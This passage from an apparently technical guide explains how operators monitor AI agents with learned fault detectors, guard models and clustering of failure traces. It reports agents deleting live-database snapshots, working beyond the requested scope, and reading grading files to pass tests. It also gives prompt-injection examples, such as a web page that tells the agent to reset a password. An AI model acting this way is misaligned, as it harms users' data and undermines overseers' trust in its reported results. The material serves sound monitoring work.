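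ProbGuard can warn only about harms that the expert has defined. For the snapshot agent, it would also need the requested scope. Its advantage over a written rule is that it can warn earlier, which matters most when the harm is hard to reverse.

### Learning from faulty runs

The second kind of learned score comes from a model that has learned to recognise faults, or can do so from general knowledge. This idea also began with `sendmail`. *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997) describes models trained on both normal runs and attacks. In a small set of tests, these models correctly identified every abnormal run. Such a model can learn that a forwarding loop is less serious than an attack, but someone has to supply examples of both.

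Labelled examples of faulty agent runs are scarce, so researchers often make them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, started with successful runs from tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated households. They changed one step in each run and had a language model write the rest as if the agent had continued from the mistake. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original, in three groups of about equal size:

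- **Task failure:** the agent reasons incorrectly or makes a wrong call.
- **Inefficiency:** the agent completes the task but repeats steps or takes a detour.
- **Unwarranted continuation:** the agent continues when the task is impossible or already finished.

The third group includes the repeated-deletion problem. The researchers created such a run by inserting a "task completed" message into a tool result and having the agent ignore it.

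TrajAD is a version of the small language model Qwen3-4B trained to decide whether a run was faulty and to identify the first faulty step. Knowing that step lets the agent return to the state before the mistake instead of starting again.

| Model | Faulty runs detected | Alarms that were correct | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without training | 69.0% | 79.1% | 5.5% |
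| Qwen3-8B without training | 69.6% | 76.2% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 82.5% | 82.9% | 53.8% |

The last column counts an answer as correct only if the model gives the right step and a roughly correct description of the error. The researchers required the description because models could score about 71.5% by guessing the step number without identifying the problem.

Half the test runs were harmless. If the detection figures refer only to the faulty half, TrajAD raised false alarms on about 17% of the harmless runs, so an operator would be unwise to let it interrupt everyday work without a further check. All the faults were synthetic. Human reviewers who checked 500 samples agreed with the labelled fault type in 96% and the labelled step in 95%. This suggests the labels are reliable, but real agents may make different mistakes, or the same ones in different proportions.

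TrajAD's ability to detect faults seems to carry over to kinds of task it was not trained on. When tested on household tasks, a version trained without them detected faults almost as well as the version trained on every kind of task, but it identified the faulty step in only 38% of cases, compared with 53%. An operator could therefore use such a model to find suspicious runs in a new setting, but should be more cautious about which step it identifies as faulty.

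Returning to an earlier step doesn't bring back a deleted snapshot, however, because TrajAD checks a run only after the latest step has finished.

### Judging an unfinished run

A judge is more useful if it can raise an alarm while there is still time to act. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a run after every step and either let it continue or raise an alarm. They trained it to catch the decisive error, the first step that, if corrected, could have turned the failed run into a success.

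The model is trained on pairs of unfinished runs that differ by one step. The first run stops just before the decisive error, and the model should let it continue. The second also includes the error, and the model should raise an alarm. Because the rest of the text is the same, the model has to learn to respond to the added step. A second round of training rewards it for identifying the step where the error occurred and the agent responsible.

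The collection contains about 2,300 runs from systems in which several agents solve mathematics, programming and research problems. Some failures are synthetic, made by inserting an error into a good run. Others occurred naturally, and a group of language models located the decisive step by majority vote. On runs held back for testing, the results were:

| Judge | Harmless runs with a false alarm | Decisive step correctly identified |
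|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without special training | 43.2% | 54.0% |
| AgentForesight | 2.4% | 59.5% |

DeepSeek's false-alarm rate is so high partly because it has to judge every step, and small error rates per step add up over a run. An operator who tests a judge only on finished runs could easily miss this.

AgentForesight's 2.4% false-alarm rate is probably lower than an operator should expect. The researchers removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a turn that didn't fit its stated goal. Agents in everyday use often make a small mistake, read the error message and correct it, and AgentForesight may raise an alarm on such runs. The failures in the dataset are also mostly wrong answers rather than misuse of tools.

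AgentForesight identified the right step in 57.7% of the natural failures in Who&When, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These runs came from other agent systems, so the training carried over to some extent. Like Advani's test, this one had no harmless runs, so a false-alarm rate could not be calculated.

In one example, an agent found the wrong town in the third step, and the other agents accepted the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never raised an alarm, and Gemini 3 Flash flagged an earlier, harmless step. AgentForesight identified the right agent but placed the error in the fifth step. A two-step delay matters little in a research task, but in a task that involves deleting data, an agent could make two wrong deletions in that time.

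*ToolSafe* (2026) instead runs the judge before each call. Its model reads the history and the proposed call, then assesses whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an outside attack, and whether the call is safe. This can prevent the first wrong deletion, but the judge has to decide without seeing the call's result.

### TraceSafe's test of guard models

Many companies use guard models, which are language models that check another model's input or output text. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can also recognise problems in the middle of a run. It compared 13 general language models acting as guards with 7 specialised guard models.

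The researchers started with multi-step tasks from a public benchmark for tool use. Five models attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept only the runs in which every call worked correctly. For each step, their software checked whether a particular fault could plausibly occur there. If so, it inserted the fault with fixed code, sometimes using a language model to supply a realistic name or value. It then cut the trace off at that point, so the guard's decision could not depend on later steps.

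The resulting collection has more than 1,000 traces and twelve types of risk in four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A web page contains an instruction to reset the administrator's password |
| Privacy leak | The agent sends a secret access key to a weather tool |
| Hallucination | The agent invents a value that the user never gave |
| Inconsistent tools | The agent uses an outdated payment tool instead of its replacement |

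Chen and colleagues conclude that current guard models are inadequate for multi-step tool use. General language models consistently outperformed the specialised guards. Performance correlated strongly with skill at handling structured data (0.79), but hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. A guard that can't reliably read nested tool names and arguments will miss a leaked key, however well it recognises dangerous requests. An operator choosing a judge should therefore test it on traces, because results on ordinary safety benchmarks are a poor guide to how well it will score them.

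Training data probably explains why TrajAD and AgentForesight did better than general models, despite the finding about specialised guards. Most specialised guards learned from prompts and replies, while these two learned from whole runs. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes AgentDoG, another guard that learned from whole runs and diagnoses them.

Longer traces did not make detection harder in TraceSafe. The guards were more accurate at later steps, apparently because they could rely more on the agent's behaviour and less on the descriptions of its tools. But Chen and colleagues made all the faults by editing good runs, and some of the twelve types, such as removing the data type from a tool's description, are only weakly connected to harm. A guard that ignores that fault may still help prevent wrong deletions, so an operator should look at the results for each risk separately.

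### The cost of a judge

A judge that rereads the trace after every step processes the early steps many times. For a run of 50 equally long steps, this takes about 25 times as many tokens as reading the finished trace once. Storing the results of earlier processing can reduce the repeated processing, and the operator could also run the judge only before destructive calls.

Judges are slow as well. In Advani's tests, the commercial language models took between 557 and 735 milliseconds per run, while Trajectory Guard, which is also cheaper to run, took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor. But Gemini 1.5 Flash detected 98% of the synthetic faults, compared with Trajectory Guard's 91%, and the two had almost the same share of correct alarms.

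Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that combines the two kinds of score. Small statistical models first select unusual sessions, then a more compute-intensive analysis determines whether they are harmful and explains why. A third layer examines individual tool calls and their arguments. The service analyzes activity after it happens, using OpenTelemetry logs, and requires the optional logging of prompt and response contents to be turned on.

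In this design, the judge can correct a false alarm from the first layer but can't catch a harmful run that the first layer scored as normal. If the first layer sends the judge 90% of harmful runs and the judge flags 80% of those, the combined detection rate is 72%. The snapshot agent's weekly mistake with the live database might never reach the judge. To find common mistakes like this, the operator should also send the judge a random sample of runs with low anomaly scores.

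## How failing traces are grouped by similarity

Rules, anomaly scores and judges all give the operator a list of suspicious runs. Suppose the snapshot agent now works for several teams, and its monitors have flagged 200 runs in a month. Reading them all takes days, and a reader may miss a mistake that occurred in eight runs scattered through the list. Clustering groups similar runs so a person can see the repetition and describe it, even if nobody had thought of the mistake before.

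### From a list of runs to a named failure mode

The procedure has seven steps:

1. **Select the traces.** The operator collects flagged runs, runs that users complained about and a random sample of the rest. Clustering can't reveal a mistake that occurs only in runs left out at this point.
2. **Choose the unit to compare.** This can be a single step, a whole trace or a short written diagnosis of what went wrong, which usually comes from a language model.
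3. **Embed each unit.** An embedding model converts each text into its embedding, or vector.
4. **Cluster the vectors.** An algorithm puts vectors that lie close together into the same group.
5. **Read samples.** Items near the centre of a cluster show what is typical of it, and items at the edge show whether it mixes different mistakes.
6. **Split or merge.** The reader separates mistakes that need different fixes and joins clusters that differ only in wording.
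7. **Name the group.** A useful name is a sentence that makes clear which runs belong and which similar runs do not.

Step 5 needs a careful check. If 6 of the 60 runs in a cluster are a different failure, a reader who picks five at random has a 58% chance of seeing none of them. These runs are more likely to be at the edge of the cluster, so it makes sense to deliberately read some from there.

In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, a language model finds the earliest clearly wrong step in each failing trace and describes it in free text. People review how these descriptions group together and write categories with explicit criteria for what to include and exclude. A language model then assigns each description to one of the categories.

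### A step, a whole trace or a diagnosis

The choice of unit determines what counts as similar. Here are three failed runs of the snapshot agent:

| Run | Task | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clean up `orders-test` | Deleted two snapshots of `orders`, the live database |
| B | Clean up `billing-test` | Deleted two snapshots of `billing`, the live database |
| C | Clean up `orders-test` | Deleted the two old snapshots, then the recent one |

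If the operator embeds single steps, the deletion calls in all three runs look like each other and like the deletions in good runs, because each consists of `delete_snapshot` and a name. Single steps are a better unit for problems visible in one step, such as a malformed argument.

If the operator embeds whole traces, A and C will probably end up in the same cluster. Most of the text in a trace is the task, the listings and the report, and these two runs share a task. Clustering may then group runs by team or database instead of by the kind of mistake the agent made.

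Grouping by written diagnosis puts runs A and B together, because in both the agent "worked on the live database instead of the test copy". This is the grouping that helps someone fix the problem, but it depends on the model diagnosing the runs correctly. If the model misreads twenty runs in the same way, they will form a tight cluster based on a mistake the agent never made.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) measured how much the representation matters, using 1,253 test tasks that at least one leading model had failed. It compared embedding each task's text with recording which of 18 models passed the task.

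| What the clusters are based on | Clusters with tasks from several benchmarks | Tasks left ungrouped |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the task | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| Which models passed | 81.2% | 20.3% |
| Mostly which models passed, with a little text | 86.7% | 3.0% |

Clusters based on text mostly stayed within one benchmark, while clusters based on results grouped tasks on different subjects that the same models did poorly on. This contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because twelve of the models had no results on three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Each of those models therefore had the same entry for every task in the three benchmarks, which would push these tasks toward the same clusters regardless of how similar they were.

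Some systems compare the structure of runs and ignore their text. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes STRACE, which groups failing traces by how often a run fails after a particular component reports an error and by the order in which components call each other, including loops and dead ends. This would group the agent that made 86 nearly identical calculations with other looping agents, whatever they were calculating. But STRACE would have no way to distinguish runs A and B from a correct cleanup, because they have the same structure and contain no error message. STRACE raised an agent's success rate on a software verification benchmark from 42.5% to 58.5%, though this result is for the whole system, not just the grouping.

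### Cosine similarity

Most systems measure how close two embeddings are by the angle between them. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, which stood for database mix-ups, deletions and messages. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and most have no such clear meaning.) Three diagnoses might then have these vectors:

| Diagnosis | Vector |
|---|---|
| P: Deleted two snapshots from the wrong database | (3, 4, 0) |
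| Q: Mistook the live database for the test one and deleted from it | (4, 3, 0) |
| R: Deleted a snapshot after telling the team that the cleanup was finished | (0, 3, 4) |

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. All three vectors here have length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the divisor is always 25:

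- P and Q: (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / 25 = 0.96
- P and R: (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / 25 = 0.48
- Q and R: (4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4) / 25 = 0.36

With a threshold of 0.9, only P and Q join.

Real diagnoses are harder to separate because they all describe agents failing at tasks, so their vectors point in roughly the same direction. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 12 failures by hand into three groups. The average similarity was 0.704 within groups and 0.656 between them, a gap of only 0.048. They then removed the shared direction by subtracting the average vector of all the failures from each failure's vector. The average similarities became 0.027 and −0.135, and the gap grew to 0.162.

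The same subtraction changes the three similarities above to 0.76, −0.92 and −0.95. P and Q are still by far the closest pair, but a threshold of 0.9 would now separate them. The operator therefore has to choose a threshold for each embedding model and way of preparing the vectors, by checking some pairs by hand.

### Chaining

A threshold applies to pairs, and this causes trouble when groups form from pairs. Take three diagnoses whose vectors point at 0, 20 and 40 degrees:

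- 0° and 20°: cos 20° = 0.94
- 20° and 40°: cos 20° = 0.94
- 0° and 40°: cos 40° = 0.77

If every pair of diagnoses that passes a similarity threshold is put in the same group, the group can include diagnoses that don't pass the threshold with each other. This is known as chaining. For example, if three diagnoses have embeddings at 20-degree intervals and the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.9, the first and second pass at 0.94, as do the second and third. All three end up together, although the first and third have a similarity of only 0.77. The diagnoses could be "deleted snapshots from the wrong database", "deleted the wrong snapshots" and "deleted one snapshot too many". Each resembles the next, but the first and last need different fixes. With five diagnoses at the same intervals, the first and last would have a similarity of only 0.17.

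A stricter rule joins two groups only if every pair of diagnoses, one from each group, passes the threshold. This prevents chaining, but it separates the middle diagnosis from one of its two neighbours, even though both are equally close to it. A compromise is to use the average similarity between the groups. In the example, the average similarity between the first two diagnoses and the third is 0.85, so the third stays out at a threshold of 0.9.

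*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) uses this compromise to merge short titles of failure modes, such as "Lack of Final Answer" and "Missing Final Answer". Its limit corresponds to an average similarity of 0.65, which would group all three diagnoses in the example. The paper warns that the result is sensitive to the limit and the embedding model, and that a title may leave out context from the full description.

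### K-means and HDBSCAN

Other algorithms form groups from the whole collection at once instead of joining pairs that pass a threshold. K-means and HDBSCAN come up most often for agent failures, and they handle a rare failure mode very differently.

Suppose the operator has 62 diagnoses. Sixty describe the same common mistake, 30 in one wording and 30 in another. The other two describe a rare leak, in which the agent sent the snapshot list to an outside address. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can place the diagnoses on a line, with the first wording at 0, the second at 4 and the two leaks at 10.

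For k-means, the operator first chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. It tries to make the sum of the squared distances between the items and their centres as small as possible. With k = 2, there are two sensible ways to divide the diagnoses:

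- **The common mistake together, the leaks apart.** The centres are at 2 and 10. Each of the 60 common diagnoses is 2 away from its centre, so the total is 60 × 2² = 240.
- **The two wordings apart, the leaks with the second.** The centres are at 0 and 4.375. The total is 30 × 0.375² + 2 × 5.625² = 67.5.

The second division has the lower total, so k-means selects it, separating two wordings of one mistake and mixing the leaks into a cluster of 32. The first division would have the lower total only if there were at least nine leaks. With k = 3, the leaks get their own cluster, but the operator doesn't know the right k in advance. *SARL* (2026), which clusters the steps of a language model's reasoning, sets k to about the square root of the number of steps. For 62 real diagnoses, that would give 8 clusters, which might isolate the leaks but would also split the common mistake across several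 clusters.

McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, point out that k-means has to assign every item to a cluster, even if the item is noise or the data contains no clear groups. They recommend HDBSCAN for exploring unfamiliar data because it can leave items ungrouped. It works as follows:

1. **Measure how crowded each item's surroundings are.** The algorithm finds the distance from each item to, for example, its fifth-nearest neighbour. This is the item's core distance, and it is large for isolated items.
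2. **Adjust the distances.** The distance between two items becomes the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. This pushes isolated items further away, so they are less likely to form a bridge between two groups.
3. **Build a tree.** With a large enough distance limit, all items are connected. As the limit shrinks, the collection breaks into smaller and smaller pieces.
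4. **Ignore small pieces.** The operator sets a minimum cluster size. If a piece below that size breaks off, its items simply drop out. A split counts only if both pieces are large enough.
5. **Keep the lasting clusters.** The algorithm chooses non-overlapping clusters that survive over a wide range of distances and still contain many items. Everything outside them stays ungrouped.

Suppose the minimum cluster size is five. When the distance limit falls below 6, the two leaks lose their connection to the diagnoses at position 4 and drop out of the cluster. Below 4, the two wordings split into separate clusters of 30, which a reader can merge. HDBSCAN keeps the leaks out of the large clusters but doesn't identify them as a failure mode. It leaves them among the ungrouped items, which may be numerous, as they were for the task texts in Saban's comparison.

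The operator could keep the leaks as a cluster by lowering the minimum size to two and using only the nearest neighbour in step 1, but on real data these settings would produce many tiny clusters. A better approach is probably to keep the higher minimum and read the ungrouped items separately, starting with those that involve deletions or messages to outside addresses. With k-means, the operator would look for a rare failure mode at the edge of each cluster.

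HDBSCAN also depends on its settings, though less directly than k-means depends on k. *ProbeLLM* (2026) measures how often two failures stay in the same cluster when the settings change. Average consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the models whose failures were clustered. The paper concludes that its results are not sensitive to the settings, but 0.55 seems too low to support that. An operator can run the algorithm with several settings and put more trust in the clusters that appear each time.

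### AgentCompass

In *AgentCompass*, Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025) describe a system their company, FutureAGI, built to monitor deployed agents. A language model takes each trace in the OpenTelemetry format, plans which parts to examine, and then examines them. It assigns each error it finds a type from a fixed list, which includes invented content, leaked personal data and redundant actions. The system then embeds text describing each error's main features and uses HDBSCAN to cluster the errors from all traces. Each cluster becomes an issue that engineers can track like any other software fault.

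AgentCompass adds one step to the standard HDBSCAN algorithm. If HDBSCAN leaves an error ungrouped, AgentCompass estimates how likely it is to belong to each existing cluster and adds it to the most likely one if the probability is high enough. This leaves fewer errors ungrouped, but a rare failure that resembles a common one may disappear into the larger cluster, as the two leaks did with k-means. The operator should therefore set a high probability threshold or mark the errors added this way.

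The researchers tested the system on TRAIL, a set of 148 traces in which people had marked the location and type of each error. The table compares the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally the strongest of the other models tested.

| Measure | AgentCompass | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the error, research tasks | 65.7% | 54.6% |
| Place and type, research tasks | 23.9% | 18.3% |
| Place of the error, software tasks | 25.0% | 23.8% |
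| Place and type, software tasks | 5.1% | 5.0% |

These figures measure how well the system finds errors, but the paper does not test the clusters themselves. It reports that customers found the system accurate and useful but gives no numbers. The low figures for identifying both the place and type of an error are a concern for the clustering, because if the descriptions are wrong, the clusters reflect what the model wrote rather than what the agent did.

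Kartik and colleagues argue that many of the apparent mistakes are real errors that the human annotators missed. In one trace, the annotators marked several badly formatted calls, and AgentCompass also flagged that the agent had ignored error messages for ten steps in a row. This example supports their argument for that trace, but they don't report how many of the extra errors were real. The other models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may write better diagnoses.

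### ProbeAgent

ProbeAgent, by Huang and colleagues, looks for failures before an agent is deployed. It generates new tasks from existing benchmarks, runs the agent on them and groups the failures. The grouping method would work equally well on recorded traces, and ProbeAgent tests it more thoroughly than AgentCompass tests its own.

A language model first explains each failure in four parts: the wrong or missing action, the stage of the task, the condition that triggered the failure and the correct action. ProbeAgent embeds this explanation together with a summary and subtracts the average vector, as described above. A language-model judge then labels a sample of failure pairs, and the software uses these labels to set two similarity thresholds. It automatically links pairs above the upper threshold, where at least 90% of the sampled pairs had the same cause, and doesn't link pairs below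 the lower threshold, where at least 98% had different causes. Between the thresholds, the judge compares each failure with its nearest neighbours.

To limit chaining, the software also requires the average similarity within each group to exceed the highest similarity between any member and any outsider by a set margin, which is 0.02 in the main analysis. If a group fails this test, the software removes its weakest links until the group splits, then tests the pieces.

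In the three-angle example, the diagnoses at 0, 20 and 40 degrees have an average similarity of 0.88. If the nearest outsider is at 90 degrees, its highest similarity to any of them is 0.64, so the group stays together. If the nearest outsider is at 70 degrees, its highest similarity is 0.87. That is less than 0.02 below the group's average, so the group breaks up, and the check then separates the remaining pair too. The method therefore keeps a loose group together if nothing else is near it, but tends to leave single items in a crowded area.

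Finally, a language model writes a description of each group, and a judge checks that it fits every member and none of the 15 most similar failures outside the group. Excluding those similar failures requires a specific description. For example, "The agent stopped after the calculation without trying to save the report" excludes a run in which the agent tried to save the file and the write failed, while "The agent didn't deliver the report" would include it.

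The researchers collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a model and its surrounding software. ProbeAgent sorted them into 565 groups and found a description that passed the check for 536. To see what the limit on chaining contributed, they ran the method with and without it on 961 failures, using a stricter margin of 0.05:

| Version | Groups | Agreement on new failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 505 | 91.8% |
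| Without the limit on chaining | 23 | 78.0% |
| One threshold, no judge for pairs | 500 | 92.1% |

Without the limit, 650 of the 961 failures ended up in a single group. In the last row, the full method sent 7,449 pairs to the judge and did no better than a plain threshold. An operator could probably drop this expensive step and keep the check on whole groups.

Agreement here means that a language model assigned a failure held back from the grouping to one of the descriptions, then confirmed that it had the same cause as the first failure in that group. The 91.8% may be too high because the same model made both decisions and failures it assigned to no group didn't count. A small test with people supports the descriptions more directly. Two annotators each read 30 failures, along with the assigned description and one from a similar group. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions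 and rejected 83.3% of the others.

The main weakness is that 361 of the 565 groups contain only one failure. These groups may describe real mistakes, but one case isn't evidence that a mistake recurs. The other 204 groups contain about four failures each on average. A stricter margin makes this worse. At 0.20, only 38 of 665 groups in the smaller collection had more than one member. Broad categories, however, hide differences between failures. When the researchers sorted the same 961 failures into eight fixed categories, the one for incomplete work contained 264 failures, which ProbeAgent had spread over 163 groups.

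ProbeAgent can also test whether an explanation is right by building new tasks that keep the supposed trigger but change details such as the data or the output format, then running the same agent on them. Each explanation was tested on at least three new tasks. For 48 of the 119 explanations tested, the failure didn't recur in any of the new tasks, and for only 20 did it recur in two-thirds or more of them. A convincing explanation of a single trace may therefore describe something peculiar to that task. The snapshot agent's operator could run a similar test by setting up several other pairs of databases with confusing names and checking whether the agent mixes them up too.

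### Self-Harness

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups failures without embeddings. It aims to have a model improve its own harness (the instructions, tools and control software around it), so each group is meant to contain failures that the same change could fix.

For each failed run, the system records a signature with three parts. These are the reason the benchmark's checker rejected the run, how the agent's behaviour contributed to this, and the general kind of behaviour involved. Two runs belong together only if all three parts match exactly. For the snapshot agent, the signatures of runs A, B and C might be:

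| Run | Reason for rejection | Role of the agent's behaviour | Kind of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Needed snapshot missing | Direct cause | Mistook live database for test |
| B | Needed snapshot missing | Direct cause | Mistook live database for test |
| C | Needed snapshot missing | Direct cause | Continued after completing the task |

A and B match, but C stays separate even though it had the same result. Chaining can't occur, because if A matches B and B matches another run, A matches that run too. No one has to choose a threshold or a number of clusters. The researchers say they aren't looking for hidden similarity of meaning between traces.

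The model then proposes small changes to the harness for the most common and fixable groups. The software accepts a change only if the agent passes more tasks in at least one of two sets and no fewer in the other. The model sees traces from only one of the sets. The final harness improved results for all three models tested on all three benchmarks. GLM-5's pass rate rose from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, which tests work across several applications, and from 52.0% to 55.5% on a set of software repairs.

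Some of the changes clearly match a recurring failure. For example, agents that often finished without the required file were told to create a first version early. But the gains come from the whole process, and the researchers didn't test whether another way of grouping the traces would have worked as well. The gains on the second set may also be slightly overstated, because the choice of which changes to keep depended partly on its results.

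### Similar texts or exact signatures

The strongest argument for embeddings is that they can match failures described in different words, which makes them better at finding failure modes that nobody has named. An exact signature works only if the model uses the same label each time. Huang and colleagues found that the labels "inconsistent-timing-artifact" and "invalid-timing-artifact" could describe the same failure, so they don't rely on matching labels to decide whether a failure has recurred. With exact matching, a new failure mode that occurs five times under five labels looks like five isolated incidents. A fixed list of labels would solve this, but a failure that nobody anticipated would have to go under an unsuitable label or "other".

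The argument against embeddings is that similar texts can describe different problems. As Zhang and colleagues note, two runs that both end with a timeout may need different changes because the agents behaved differently. Small differences in wording can also matter. "Deleted the snapshot before the approval arrived" and "deleted the snapshot after the approval arrived" share almost every word, but only the first describes a violation. An embedding may well place them close together, while a signature with a separate field for approval would distinguish them.

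Signatures are also more stable over time than clusters. If the operator adds next month's runs and clusters everything again, the boundaries may move, and a cluster that had 20 runs may have 14 for reasons unrelated to the agent. This makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. The number of runs with a given signature stays comparable from month to month, as long as the model that assigns the labels doesn't change.

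Both methods depend on a language model to explain what went wrong, so they are more similar than they first appear. If the model writes only that "a needed snapshot is missing", neither method can distinguish a failure caused by a confused database name from one caused by a planted instruction. Better explanations would probably improve the results more than a better clustering algorithm would.

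Signatures also require evidence that a run failed. Zhang and colleagues could get it from the benchmark's checker, but in everyday use it has to come from a complaint, a broken rule or a judge's alarm.

For most operators, the sensible choice is to use embeddings to discover groups, then exact definitions to count them. None of the three papers compares the two methods on the same traces, so an operator who wants to rely on only one should test both. A simple test is to have a person judge, for 100 pairs of failures, whether the same fix would prevent both, and then check how often each method's groups match those judgments. Many of the pairs should look alike, since almost any method can separate a wrong deletion from a badly formatted report.

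## What clustering has revealed and what it misses

Clustering has exposed faults in agents already in use. The most detailed account is *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), which describes a system that the company Rival built to study its own agents. Taxi splits every run into steps and computes an embedding for each step. In the simplest version, k-means sorts the steps into clusters and a language model names each cluster from a small sample. In a fuller version, a coding agent builds a tree of clusters, reading, splitting, merging and naming them itself. Users can also query the full text of every step, for example to count how often an error message appeared. Forming the clusters takes no language-model calls, so Taxi can cover every step instead of a sample.

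### Five faults in production

Dar lists five faults that users of Taxi found this way:

| What the cluster contained | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Searches that returned nothing | A search tool silently reported "no match" for valid patterns |
| Steps outside the stated task | The agent investigated more than the one input the user had named |
| Lookups of the same infrastructure fact | Every run rediscovered information that never changed |
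| "Tool not found", retries, then giving up | The agent assumed it had a tool that nobody had installed |
| Nearly identical login failures at one service | An access token was no longer valid |

A reader of any single run would probably have missed most of these problems. An empty search result is normal, and the agent usually tried something else and often finished its task. Only a large number of similar empty results suggested that the tool was broken. The repeated lookups added thousands of steps in total but very few to each run. The missing tool and the invalid token caused visible errors, but in a single run these look like a local problem the agent can work around.

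The scope violation is the only one of the five that counts as misuse. Clustering was also least necessary there, because a judge that compared the steps with the user's instructions could have found the problem in one run, although clustering did show that it was systematic.

Dar calls these cases anecdotal. He doesn't report how many clusters were harmless or how many faults the clusters missed, so the cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Rival also chose which cases to publish. Most of the cases came from the simple k-means version, so an operator can try the method without much preparation.

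### Grouping by subject or by behaviour

Dar also ran Taxi on public data from SastBench, a benchmark in which an agent decides whether warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws are correct. Four models reviewed the same 2,737 warnings, which produced 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps.

Dar sorted these steps in two ways. Using text patterns, such as tool names and stock phrases, Dar found 29 groups that described what the agent was doing, such as tracing data through a program or recovering from an error. Using embeddings on each tool's steps separately, Dar found 36 groups that described what the code was about, such as database queries, web redirects or container settings.

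This is a problem for finding misuse with embeddings, because misuse is a kind of behaviour. Embeddings may scatter the snapshot agent's bad deletions across clusters for different databases. A text pattern could match them all, but someone has to think of it first.

One possible solution is to hide the subject before grouping. In another experiment, Dar had a small decision model score 11,760 steps for mistakes, with file names, paths and programming languages masked. The software then built categories from the 594 highest-scoring steps, with instructions to ignore the type of flaw, the repository and the language. The 28 categories described behaviour, such as repeating a failed call unchanged or treating a failed search as confirmation. This experiment didn't use embeddings, so it doesn't show that masking alone would fix them. The snapshot agent's operator would also have to mask names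 carefully, because replacing both `orders` and `orders-test` with "database" would hide the most important difference between them. Replacing them with "live database" and "test database" would preserve it.

Grouping by subject can still be useful. All four models correctly judged only about a quarter of the warnings about browser code and network security, but almost all of those about third-party code. An operator might similarly find that an agent does badly with a particular database.

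The most unusual runs were often correct. Dar used a transition model like the one described earlier to find the runs with the least likely sequences of steps. In these runs, the agent tended to read test files, templates and configuration, and most ended with the agent correctly dismissing the warning because the code was not used in production.

Correct and incorrect runs also looked much alike. Dar used cosine similarity to compare how often each kind of behaviour occurred in each run. Runs by two models on the same warning had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for runs by one model on two different warnings. Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts were only 0.022 less similar than pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and reached opposite conclusions. If the snapshot agent misjudges which database is the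 test copy, the order of its steps may not reveal the mistake either.

A large group of failures can also point to a fault in the benchmark instead of the agent. All four models gave the wrong verdict on 574 warnings, when about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. A text search showed that 265 of these warnings came from one repository, where the code the agents cited looked vulnerable. Dar suggests that some of the benchmark's labels for that repository may be wrong.

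### Assigning failures to known groups

Once the clusters have names, the operator needs a way to assign new runs to them. Taxi's simple version puts each new step in the cluster with the nearest centre. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) found in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* that a language model did this much better, though they worked with robots instead of software agents.

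The method starts with recordings of failures. One model watches each recording and explains what went wrong. A second model groups the explanations several times, using differently worded prompts, and combines the results into one list of failure modes. The second model then rereads each explanation and assigns it to the failure modes that fit.

The researchers tested this on RoboFail, a collection of robot failures. The language model reached an F1 of 85.53%, compared with 32.41% for assigning each explanation to the cluster with the most similar embedding. The true gap may be smaller, because the language model could choose several failure modes or none, while the embedding method always chose exactly one. The researchers don't explain who decided which assignments were correct. They also don't mention subtracting the average vector from the embeddings, which Huang and colleagues do to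 reduce the similarity that all descriptions of agent failures share. And RoboFail has only 130 recordings, all of robots doing household tasks.

The F1 scores also measure only how well each method sorted the explanations, some of which were wrong. Another language model judged that the explanations matched those of experts in 76% of the simulated recordings and 57% of the real ones.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the failure modes were real. A robot that navigated offices kept colliding with obstacles such as thin objects and featureless walls. When the researchers collected extra training data in places with these features, the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same amount of data collected evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%.

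### Misuse in runs that met their goal

Gupta and colleagues used only recordings of failures, and a robot that hits a wall is easy to notice. ProbeAgent likewise groups only runs that a checker has rejected. But an agent can misuse a tool and still complete its task, so an operator who clusters only failed runs will not see that misuse.

Collecting only failed runs can exclude the runs that matter most. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded the system calls of OpenAI's Codex on 77 tasks, with three models and three runs per task. In the cases where all three runs passed the tests, the agent had done something unrelated to the task 18% of the time and had read the files used to grade its work 7% of the time. Reading the grading files may help an agent pass, so a collection of failed runs would tend to omit this behaviour.

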